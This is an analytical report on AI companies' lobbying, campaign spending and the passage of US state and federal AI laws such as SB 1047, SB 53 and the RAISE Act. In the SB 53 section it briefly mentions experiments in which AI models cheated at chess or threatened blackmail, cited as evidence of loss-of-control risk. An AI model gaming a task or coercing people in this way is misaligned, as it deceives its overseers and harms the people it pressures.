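
British companies don't have to report what they spend on lobbying, so nobody can calculate a British total for AI lobbying from official records. Government departments list ministers' meetings with outside organisations and briefly state the purpose of each. A separate register covers consultants who lobby ministers for clients, but not companies' own staff.

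*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that 77% of the registered meetings senior European Commission members held on AI in 2023 were with industry. The figure comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act that year, which gave the companies it would regulate a reason to ask for meetings, and the share may have changed since. We found no equivalent count of AI meetings in Brussels or London for 2025 or 2026.

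### AI developers and larger technology firms

American filings give more detail. The table's 2025 totals are Bloomberg figures cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and its figures for the first half of 2026 come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Quartz (2026).

| Company | Period | Federal lobbying ($m) | Average per quarter ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
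| Meta | 2025 | 26.3 | 6.6 |
| Amazon | 2025 | 17.9 | 4.5 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 2025 | 13.1 | 3.3 |
| Microsoft | 2025 | 9.4 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia (chips) | 2025 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI | January to June 2026 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

Companies that mainly develop AI still spend much less on lobbying than the largest technology firms, but their spending is growing faster. Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) and $5.9 million a year later (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Over the same year, the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia rose 61% to about $7.5 million, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the government watchdog POGO.

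Nvidia accounts for much of that combined figure. POGO puts the increase from the second quarter to the third at 23%, so the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second. OpenAI and Anthropic spent $3.2 million of that, and Nvidia spent the rest, nearly half. Nvidia's campaign to sell chips to China concerns a different law from the ones that would require safety tests.

Totals for all AI-related lobbying are much larger and harder to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and that Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. Some of the growth in spending may be technology lobbying relabelled as AI work. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology lobbying group, told Bloomberg Government that anyone who had lobbied on technology policy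 had "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist.

Counts of lobbyists also don't separate AI from other subjects. Six firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic, employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, or one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). Alphabet and Meta, which lobby on many subjects besides AI, employed 174 of them. In the same quarter, Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in lobbying spending by 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations. OpenAI and Anthropic spent $2.6 million that quarter, about an eighth as much.

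Even a complete total of AI lobbying spending would not measure pressure against regulation. Anthropic, which has asked for compulsory safety tests and stricter chip controls, accounted for 62% of the two developers' lobbying spending in the second quarter of 2026, although Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an AI safety group, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Spending may also rise because legislation is coming. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills, and a company with more bills to fight or support will hire more lobbyists. High spending in a year of strict new laws could therefore mean that lobbying failed, or that the laws would have been stricter without it.

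### What insiders perceived in 2024

Wei and colleagues studied how companies use their access. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly in the United States, including a current and a former congressional staffer. They showed the interviewees a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Channel | Interviews that named it | How it works |
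|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists hold private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies steer research through funding and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts or publicise favourable ones |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to engineers and famous executives |
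| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence officials through press coverage |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Companies offer campaign money, speaking invitations or other favours |
| Information overload | 1 | Companies send officials more material than they can assess |

These numbers measure what experts perceived, not what changed policy. The list may have prompted some answers, and Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about industry's influence. They mainly feared that rules would be weak or absent, and only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation against competitors.

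The low count for donations is out of date, because the big AI political committees did not exist until 2025. The low count for information overload, however, fits the later finding by Tran and colleagues that businesses cited fewer sources than other groups in their comments to federal agencies.

### Arguments in private

Few documents from private meetings about AI are public, and Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law that lets people request government records. The interviews partly fill this gap, and they suggest that companies say much the same in private as in public. One interviewee said companies regularly told policymakers that the United States could win an "AI arms race" with China only if it avoided regulating general-purpose AI. Other interviewees had heard that safety rules would hold back innovation, or that openly released models should not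 be regulated because they drive economic growth.

Insiders also described several forms of technical reassurance. A think-tank leader said that companies announced voluntary safety frameworks partly to show policymakers that they were building AI thoughtfully, and had seen them choose examples of responsible practice to suggest that government had less need to intervene. Both tactics support the claim that existing safeguards are enough. An expert at a technical research organisation described a bolder argument, that the engineers who build AI don't fear it because they understand it. Officials who accept this argument don't need to be promised a technical fix, because they no longer see a danger.

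A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue "in the technical weeds", where they can produce more statistics than anyone else. Such arguments can lead a legislator to drop a strict rule even if the legislator doesn't believe that safety is nearly solved. They can also improve the rule, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge.

None of the experts Wei and colleagues quote describes a company promising that alignment research would soon make law unnecessary. Reassurance about current safeguards may be more common in private than it was at the Senate hearings, but they did not count how often companies used each argument. Their interviewees were also mostly observers of lobbying, not the officials companies were trying to persuade. The lack of any such account is still useful evidence, because OpenAI's Superalignment team was still at work when the interviews took place.

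Wei and colleagues note, citing press reports, that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. A company's public statements can therefore understate how hard it argues against a bill. Researchers are more likely to obtain companies' emails and briefing papers from Brussels or London, where they can request documents from the institutions that draft most laws.

### The aides who went to Austin

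Congressional aides write much of the text of bills, so companies try to reach them as well as the members they serve. In May 2026 the ITI Institute, a non-profit linked to a technology trade association, took a dozen aides to Austin, Texas, for three days. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that they had tours, dinners and briefings with companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell. The group included senior lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI and an aide to Tom Emmer, the third-ranking House Republican. The legislative directors of Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who co-chair the House Democrats' AI task force, went too.

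Four days after the aides returned, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of a federal AI law. It would stop states from making new AI rules for three years. The trade association, which had lobbied for federal law to override state rules, praised the draft.

The timing is poor evidence that the trip influenced the text, even though it looks suspicious. The draft is 269 pages long and could not have been written in four days, so most of it must have existed before the aides left. The trade association also wanted voluntary safety standards, but the draft would require large developers to undergo independent safety audits twice a year. Even if the association's lobbying produced the limit on state laws, it did not prevent the audit requirement. Drafts from before and after the trip would show whether any wording changed.

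The trip does show unequal access. Shaw describes three days with companies that wanted to block state rules, and few consumer groups could afford to offer the same. But access and campaign money did not always come from the same side. Foushee, whose aide went to Austin, also had more than $1 million in support from groups sceptical of AI, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026).

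### What the political committees bought

American companies and individuals can give unlimited sums to "super PACs", political committees that spend on elections without coordinating with candidates. Before the November 2026 midterms, AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

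Most of the spending on congressional races came from two networks with opposing aims. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the group as punishing lawmakers who promote state rules. Its main donors are Greg Brockman of OpenAI, his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

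Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has also given millions to an associated non-profit, on condition that the money is not spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) compiles the results of the closest contests, some of which appear below.

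| Race | Network and position | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future against Alex Bores | Over $8.1m | Bores lost |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First for Alex Bores | About $15m | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and a pro-data-centre committee for Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8m | Graham lost |
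| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $260,000 | Moskowitz won |
| Florida 25th District | Public First for Scott Singer (Republican) | $857,000 | Singer lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $274,000 | Ricketts won |

The New York primary in June was by far the largest fight. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on it, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. Bores, a member of the state assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on the safety of the most capable models. He lost, as Leading the Future wanted, even though Public First spent nearly twice as much. But Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher,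 had also campaigned on AI safety.

Party affiliation explains the general-election results better than AI money does. Democrats won at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most of the Republicans backed by either network lost. In Florida, Public First outspent Leading the Future by more than three to one, but its Republican candidate lost by five points.

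In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future, which had started with about $100 million, finished the campaign with just over $20 million.

### Why win rates mislead

A committee can improve its record by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC and a model for the AI committees, claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races (about 92%). White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only ten of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to losing causes.

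Fairshake's win rate is weak evidence that its money changed results. On White's figures, it had 84 wins in 92 races, or 91%. If its money had no effect, and the 74 favourites all won while the 18 competitive races went like coin tosses, it would expect 74 + 9 = 83 wins, or 90%.

AI committees also preferred safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on candidates who were likely to win, so a high win rate would be very weak evidence that its spending affected the results.

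Losses can also mislead, by making campaign money look less effective than it was. Donors may spend most on a friendly candidate who is already in trouble, and the candidate may then lose by less than they would have without the money. The side that crypto and AI committees supported lost nine of the first 12 competitive races to be decided (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). These results are weak evidence about AI money in particular, because crypto committees provided about $170 million of the two industries' $250 million. A better test would compare each result with independent forecasts made before the committees spent the money.

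Donors may care more about influencing lawmakers than about winning elections. A donation to an incumbent who is sure to win can earn goodwill, and a costly attack on one candidate can frighten many others. White thinks that much of the crypto committees' power came from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the losses of 2026 have weakened it.

Fear of campaign spending can influence officials before anyone spends money. In 2023 Horowitz announced that his investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, would support candidates who shared its view of technology and oppose those who didn't. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. If an official then quietly dropped a bill, neither the lobbying filings nor the election results would show it.

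The new Congress will provide better evidence. Researchers could compare how members backed by the committees vote on AI bills with how similar members without that backing vote. Donors may have chosen candidates who already agreed with them, so researchers would need to account for this, perhaps by comparing members whose earlier votes or statements on AI were the same.

### What voters said in November

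More than half of voters told NBC's exit pollsters that AI data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, though only 3% of respondents to an NBC poll in October had called data centres the country's most important issue (Reason, *It was a data center election after all*, 2026). The two results are compatible because a voter can name only one top issue but call several issues major.

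It is less clear how many votes the issue of data centres changed. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most voters who opposed data centres supported Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one built nearby, but still voted mainly for Republicans. Democrats who stressed data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason magazine suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set them apart.

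Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In South Carolina, Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", so the industry's support may have cost her votes. All these candidates also benefited from a very good year for Democrats.

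Lau and colleagues think voters gave lawmakers a mandate to act on AI. The exit polls support a mandate on data centres, which people associate mainly with higher electricity bills, but offer little evidence of voters' views on audits or safety tests for advanced models. A voter who wants cheaper electricity may have no opinion on whether a developer should test its models for biological weapons risks.

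### When heavy lobbying lost

Money does not explain everything, since the better-funded side sometimes loses important votes. Large technology companies supported a proposed ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. The European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha failed to keep general-purpose models out of the EU's AI Act. In New York, the network that spent more on Bores's race lost it.

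Money may still improve a side's chances. Lobbyists can weaken a law they can't stop, and a defeated proposal can return. Less than a year after the Senate vote, Obernolte and Trahan's draft included a narrower limit on state laws, this time with compulsory audits. A company with permanent staff in Washington can wait for such an opportunity, but a volunteer campaign may have dissolved by then.

Public attention probably matters too. A senator who votes to ban all state AI laws can expect to hear from governors, parents and local newspapers, but few constituents will notice if the same senator accepts a narrower definition of which models need an audit. Lobbying should therefore affect the details of a law more than whether it passes. Officials also find it hardest to challenge companies' technical knowledge on those details. In December 2025, for example, the administration allowed Nvidia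 to sell a powerful chip to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Congress held no public vote on the decision.

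## Votes and vetoes in the US states

State legislatures have passed more AI laws than Congress, so researchers can study what legislators did as well as what they said. The best comparison comes from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024 and signed a milder one by the same senator a year later.

### Party and the economy

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, gathered 181 state AI bills from 2018 to August 2022, of which 27 became law. They found that states were less likely to pass an AI law when unemployment or inflation was high. They suggest that legislators avoid the subject in hard times because voters think AI destroys jobs.

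The growth argument explains this pattern less well. A state that needs jobs might avoid burdening AI companies, but it should welcome bills that promote AI, and the 181 bills included both kinds. Utah, for example, set up a partnership between universities and companies. The inflation result is also weak evidence, because the researchers used the national rate, which is the same for every state. They had only a handful of values to compare, and the pandemic or anything else that changed in those years could explain the result.

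Parinandi and colleagues also analysed more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 final roll calls. On bills that protected consumers, they estimated that a Democrat had a 99.8% chance of voting yes and a Republican 84%. Even the Republican figure is high because most bills that reach a final vote pass. On other AI bills, such as those promoting economic development, they found no clear difference between the parties. Votes on AI became more partisan over the period.

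These results show that party mattered for some AI bills before the release of ChatGPT. They can't show which arguments persuaded anyone, because the researchers recorded votes and economic conditions, not the reasons legislators gave.

### What legislators believed

Few state legislators seem to have expected AI's risks to be easy to solve. In late 2021 and early 2022, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states as a follow-up to the email experiment. Respondents chose between the statement that AI's benefits are tremendous and its social and ethical risks "will not be too difficult to address", and the statement that those risks are a major concern that innovators should take more seriously. The second was the choice of 73%, including 70% of Republicans. On a separate question, 65% said it was better to start regulating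 AI now than to wait.

The first statement resembles the promised technical fix, but it didn't specify that researchers would solve the problem, and it concerned social and ethical risks in general, not loss of control. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, and none came from California or Texas. Those who answered may have been unusually interested in AI.

The parties disagreed more about how to regulate. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with only 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight. Republicans also ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among the groups worth listening to.

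Jacobson and colleagues then traced four laws through hearings and votes. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. An early version would have required proof that these tools were free from bias. Some opponents denied that there was any racial bias, and legislators also argued about whether such proof was feasible. The sponsor dropped the requirement but kept a rule opening the tools to public inspection, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously.

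Jeff Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, a leading supporter of the Idaho bill, told legislators to let academics look for a solution to racial bias and to demand transparency whether or not the academics found one. The coalition lobbied for regulation because its members, who insure bail payments, stood to lose business if courts used the software to release more people without bail.

In Colorado in 2021, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed or sought to weaken a bill on insurers' use of AI. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. The bill passed on a party-line vote, with Republicans against. A year later the state passed a bill restricting facial recognition in schools and policing. Six academics testified in favour of it, only two witnesses testified against it, and some Republicans voted for it.

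Illinois legislators from both parties agreed in 2019 that employers must tell job applicants when AI analyses their video interviews and get their consent. A small group of Republicans voted against a 2021 amendment that also required some employers to report applicants' race. Some critics thought even a reporting duty would burden small businesses too much.

Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, so their cases can't show which arguments defeat a bill. SB 1047 is the best-documented example of a bill that was defeated.

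### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to a later summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill required a developer to have a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down before training began. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would check compliance, and a new state board would oversee the system.

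A first offence could cost a developer up to 10% of what it spent on computing power to train the model, and a repeat offence up to 30%. If the developer spent $100 million on computing power, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million.

California's SB 1047 had wide support in the legislature. The Senate approved it 32 to 1 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024), and the Assembly passed it 41 to 9 (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*).

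### What Anthropic asked for and got

In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told legislators that it would support the bill if they amended it. The company wrote that AI safety was "a nascent field where best practices are the subject of original scientific research". It said its leaders had spent months on its voluntary safety framework, but found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. It argued that a state agency with no experience of building AI models might therefore require precautions that didn't work.

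Anthropic concluded that the state should make developers publish a safety protocol but let them decide its contents, and that a developer should share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes and the reasons for them. Calvin, who is now at Encode AI, worked at the time for a group sponsoring the bill. The table compares some of Anthropic's requests with the amended bill and with SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025.

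| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | Anthropic's reason | SB 1047 after amendment | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no enforcement before harm occurs | Nobody yet knows which precautions work | Fines only for harm or imminent risk, but courts could still intervene earlier | Fines for breaking disclosure duties or the developer's own framework |
| No Frontier Model Division, a proposed regulator | It would set standards in a field without established practices | Abolished, with some powers moved to an existing agency | No new regulator |
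| 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | A short deadline distracts people who are handling the incident | Unchanged | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| No customer checks by cloud providers | They duplicate federal rules | Unchanged | No such checks |
| Whistleblower rules for employees only | Contractors could include thousands of businesses | Simpler duties for contractors | Employees only |

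The first two requests rested mainly on the argument that the science was immature, and Wiener granted much of both within a month. Calvin writes that the limit on fines answered worries about "premature enforcement". Wiener said he believed he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. This is good evidence that the requests influenced the bill, because they were specific, the changes followed quickly, and Wiener named Anthropic.

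It is less clear that the argument itself persuaded Wiener. He may have wanted the support of a leading AI developer and made the changes it asked for, whatever its reasons. He also granted some requests that had nothing to do with science, such as removing a rule on uniform prices for computing power.

Six days after the amendments, Anthropic cited the immaturity of safety science as a reason to support the bill as well as a reason to avoid strict rules. It told Newsom that requiring safety protocols would push companies to invest in the missing research and not only in more powerful models. It also predicted that prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", and the two-year mark came in August 2026. Anthropic estimated that serious misuse of AI might be possible within one to three years, so the danger could arrive before the science was ready.

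### OpenAI and a member of Congress

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter dated the same day as Anthropic's. It argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government because it involved national security. It said a single federal framework would help America keep its lead over countries like China, while SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead engineers to leave California. These arguments concern competition and growth; OpenAI did not claim that safety science was too immature or that its researchers would soon solve alignment. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024).

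Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made the argument about immature science more forcefully. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". The bill relied on standards and tests that nobody had yet developed, including federal guidance. Lofgren asked California's legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

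Lofgren seems to have believed this argument. She supported the bill's whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing centre for researchers, neither of which depends on reliable safety tests, as we would expect if her real objection was to immature tests. But she also warned that companies might leave California or withhold models there, that developers would stop publishing open models, and that the bill neglected proven harms such as discrimination. Lofgren represents part of Silicon Valley, so her constituents' jobs gave her another reason to oppose the bill. She still opposed it after the August amendments, although House Science Committee Democrats acknowledged that these had made it more flexible.

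### Newsom's reasons

In the veto message, Newsom (2024) gave several reasons, which the table matches to the arguments defined earlier.

| Newsom's statement | Matching argument |
|---|---|
| Ways of addressing catastrophic risk are changing quickly, and rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science" | Immature science |
| Federal and state experts are still working on guidance and risk analyses | Immature science |
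| The bill might curtail innovation that serves the public | Growth |
| California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies | Growth, by implication |
| Smaller models may be as dangerous as the ones the bill covers, so it could create a false sense of security | None |
| The bill ignores whether a system is used in a risky setting, and sets strict standards even for basic functions | None |

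Newsom did not mention China. He also rejected OpenAI's main point, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. He came closest to citing a promised technical fix when he wrote that "strategies and solutions" for catastrophic risk were rapidly evolving. But he concluded that rules must keep pace with the technology, not that the solutions would make rules unnecessary. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

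Lofgren's letter may have influenced Newsom's wording. She had supported governance against "demonstrable risks to public safety", and he used the same phrase seven weeks later. But the phrase is natural enough that both could have chosen it independently, and borrowed wording wouldn't prove that her argument changed the decision.

SB 53 allows a better test, because if a reason in the veto message had been decisive, Newsom would probably have vetoed a later bill with the same fault. SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Like SB 1047, it does not distinguish between risky and harmless uses of a model. The two objections that match none of the arguments therefore applied to SB 53 about as strongly as to SB 1047, but Newsom signed SB 53. Unless he changed his mind about those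 objections, they were probably not decisive in 2024.

SB 53 is consistent with both the immature-science and growth arguments, because it requires no particular safety test and is also cheaper to comply with. Lobbying could also explain the difference. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). California's Chamber of Commerce was among the groups that asked for a veto. Newsom would not say in a veto message that he wanted to please the bill's opponents, so the published documents can't settle which reason was decisive.

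### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group led by three academics and policy experts to recommend an approach. Their June 2025 report emphasised transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to put some of its recommendations into law. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models or require developers to be able to shut a model down.

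Concerns about immaturity and objections from opponents both affected the bill's audit requirement. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed yearly independent audits but delayed them until 2030 to give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow, a reason close to the immature-science argument. By September the requirement had been removed. The committee listed the removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns", although Newsom's experts had emphasised independent evaluation. If immaturity had been the only problem, legislators could have kept the 2030 date or chosen a later one.

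Legislators made other concessions to the bill's opponents at the same time, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections. The committee did not say who had asked for each change. The registered opponents included several technology trade groups. Three business associations said they would remain opposed without further amendments. In a joint letter, they thanked Wiener for improving the bill but called even a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error.

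The same associations objected that small developers could also build dangerous models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Newsom had made much the same point in 2024, and his experts had advised against thresholds based on a developer's size, but legislators kept the revenue threshold.

OpenAI (2025) again argued from competition in August, when it warned against a patchwork of state rules and asked readers to imagine the Space Race under one. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to let companies satisfy state law by following federal or international frameworks. The September version of SB 53 let a state agency accept federal rules as a substitute if they were at least as strict. This gave OpenAI part of what it wanted, but did not exempt companies that followed weaker rules.

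Safety science does not appear to have matured between the two bills. Better science would have let legislators write stricter tests into SB 53, but they removed the tests altogether. The evidence of danger had grown faster than the means of measuring safety. The committee cited an international scientific report from January 2025 and experiments in which models cheated at chess or threatened blackmail, but still described the evidence on loss of control as small and growing. SB 53 therefore passed mainly because Wiener had fitted it to what the science could support and the bill's opponents would accept, and because the governor's own experts had endorsed the approach.

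### New York and Connecticut

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. Like SB 53, it required safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections, but several of its terms were stricter. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and protected contractors as well as employees who reported dangers. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But it didn't require a public report on each model, and it had no procedure for reviewing its definitions as technology changed.

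Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amendments reduced the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. A wish to limit companies' costs, or to match California, explains the lower fines better than immature science does, since a company doesn't need a reliable safety test to report an incident on time.

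In 2026 Connecticut's SB 5 became law although industry had asked the governor for a veto, so such a request is not always enough to stop an AI bill. The argument that regulation hurts growth may be weaker in Connecticut than in California, because few leading AI developers are based in Connecticut, while California's governor has to worry about losing them.

### Voluntary frameworks become law

Companies had offered their safety frameworks as evidence that they were already managing the risks. By May 2024, when 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks, the frameworks had also given legislators a model to copy. Anthropic told California that SB 1047's protocols resembled its own policy and those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that following its policy was a reasonable burden for a company of its size. This made it harder for developers to argue that a similar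 legal duty would be unworkable.

SB 53 turned the voluntary practice into a duty. A large developer must write and publish a framework, follow it, and not make misleading statements about doing so. California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, but the developer still decides what level of danger calls for extra protection and what that protection should be.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 in September. It argued in a letter to legislators that without a law, competition might tempt developers to weaken their safety programmes. It contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". Amodei made the same distinction to KQED, saying that SB 1047's precise tests would have been too rigid and would soon have become outdated.

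The arrangement has a weakness that Anthropic described in 2024. If the law only requires openness, a company can publish a very weak framework and risk little except public disapproval. It may even have a reason to promise less, since it can be fined for breaking a promise but not for declining to make one. Anthropic proposed liability for catastrophes as a stronger incentive. The amended SB 1047 linked a developer's liability to the quality of its protocol, but SB 53 did not.

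Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted further rules from the state, a year after it had warned California's governor against a patchwork of rules. The incidents may have changed OpenAI's view of the danger, but stricter rules could also burden its competitors, and the timing is consistent with either motive.

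### Where immature science changed the text

The immature-science argument plausibly affected what these laws require, even though it cannot be shown to have caused the veto. The clearest cases are changes where the stated reason was a limit on what people could test or predict:

- Idaho removed the requirement to prove that software was free from bias, partly because legislators doubted that anyone could do so.
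- SB 1047 originally made developers specify their tests before training a model. Wiener moved the duty to just before release because developers often revise their tests as they go.
- SB 1047 first demanded "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm. Wiener changed this to "reasonable care" because models behave unexpectedly and developers can't foresee every harm.
- An early version of SB 53 postponed audits until 2030 because there were too few qualified auditors.

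Each change suited companies, and some might have happened for that reason alone, but the stated reasons fit the changes closely. Someone who only wanted to save companies money could have cut fines or exempted more developers, as California's legislators did in September 2025, without changing when developers had to describe their tests.

The bills, letters and veto message show no similar influence from the promise that researchers will solve alignment. Anthropic expressed some technical optimism in July 2024, when it wrote that developers could in principle train AI systems to refuse to take part in destruction, but it used this to argue for more legal responsibility. It reasoned that a developer that can train its model to refuse has a duty to try, unlike a laptop maker, which can't stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack.

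## Decisions in Washington where the explanations predict different results

Federal officials have had to weigh rivalry with China against a chipmaker's sales, and economic growth against the demands of governors and parents. The table lists five such decisions and what officials would have chosen if only one consideration had mattered.

| Decision | Promised technical fix | Competition | Growth | Lobbying | Outcome |
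|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban state AI laws for ten years? (July 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Let Nvidia sell a powerful chip to China? (December 2025) | No prediction | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ask developers to share new models with the government before release? (May and June 2026) | No | Briefly, if at all | Briefly, if at all | Companies disagreed | Yes, for a shorter period than planned |
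| Slow down AI development? (September 2026) | No | No | No | Yes, from leading developers | No |
| Restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips? (November 2026) | No prediction | Yes | No | No | Yes |

### The moratorium that lost 99 to 1

In spring 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws was holding American companies back and making it harder for them to compete with China (WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*). The moratorium was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, and two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, supported it (Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025)). Every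 explanation in the table therefore predicted that it would stay in the bill.

The Senate's rules made the moratorium harder to defend. A budget bill can pass with a simple majority, but only if its provisions mainly concern spending or taxes. Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, therefore made the moratorium a condition for states that wanted extra federal money for broadband (Inside Privacy). The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank that opposed the moratorium, argued that the new wording threatened the whole $42.5 billion broadband programme, not just the $500 million the bill added. Some Republicans objected to putting popular grants at risk, and others thought their own states had valuable AI laws (Axios, 2025). The broadband condition gave senators who cared about their states' economies a reason to vote against the moratorium.

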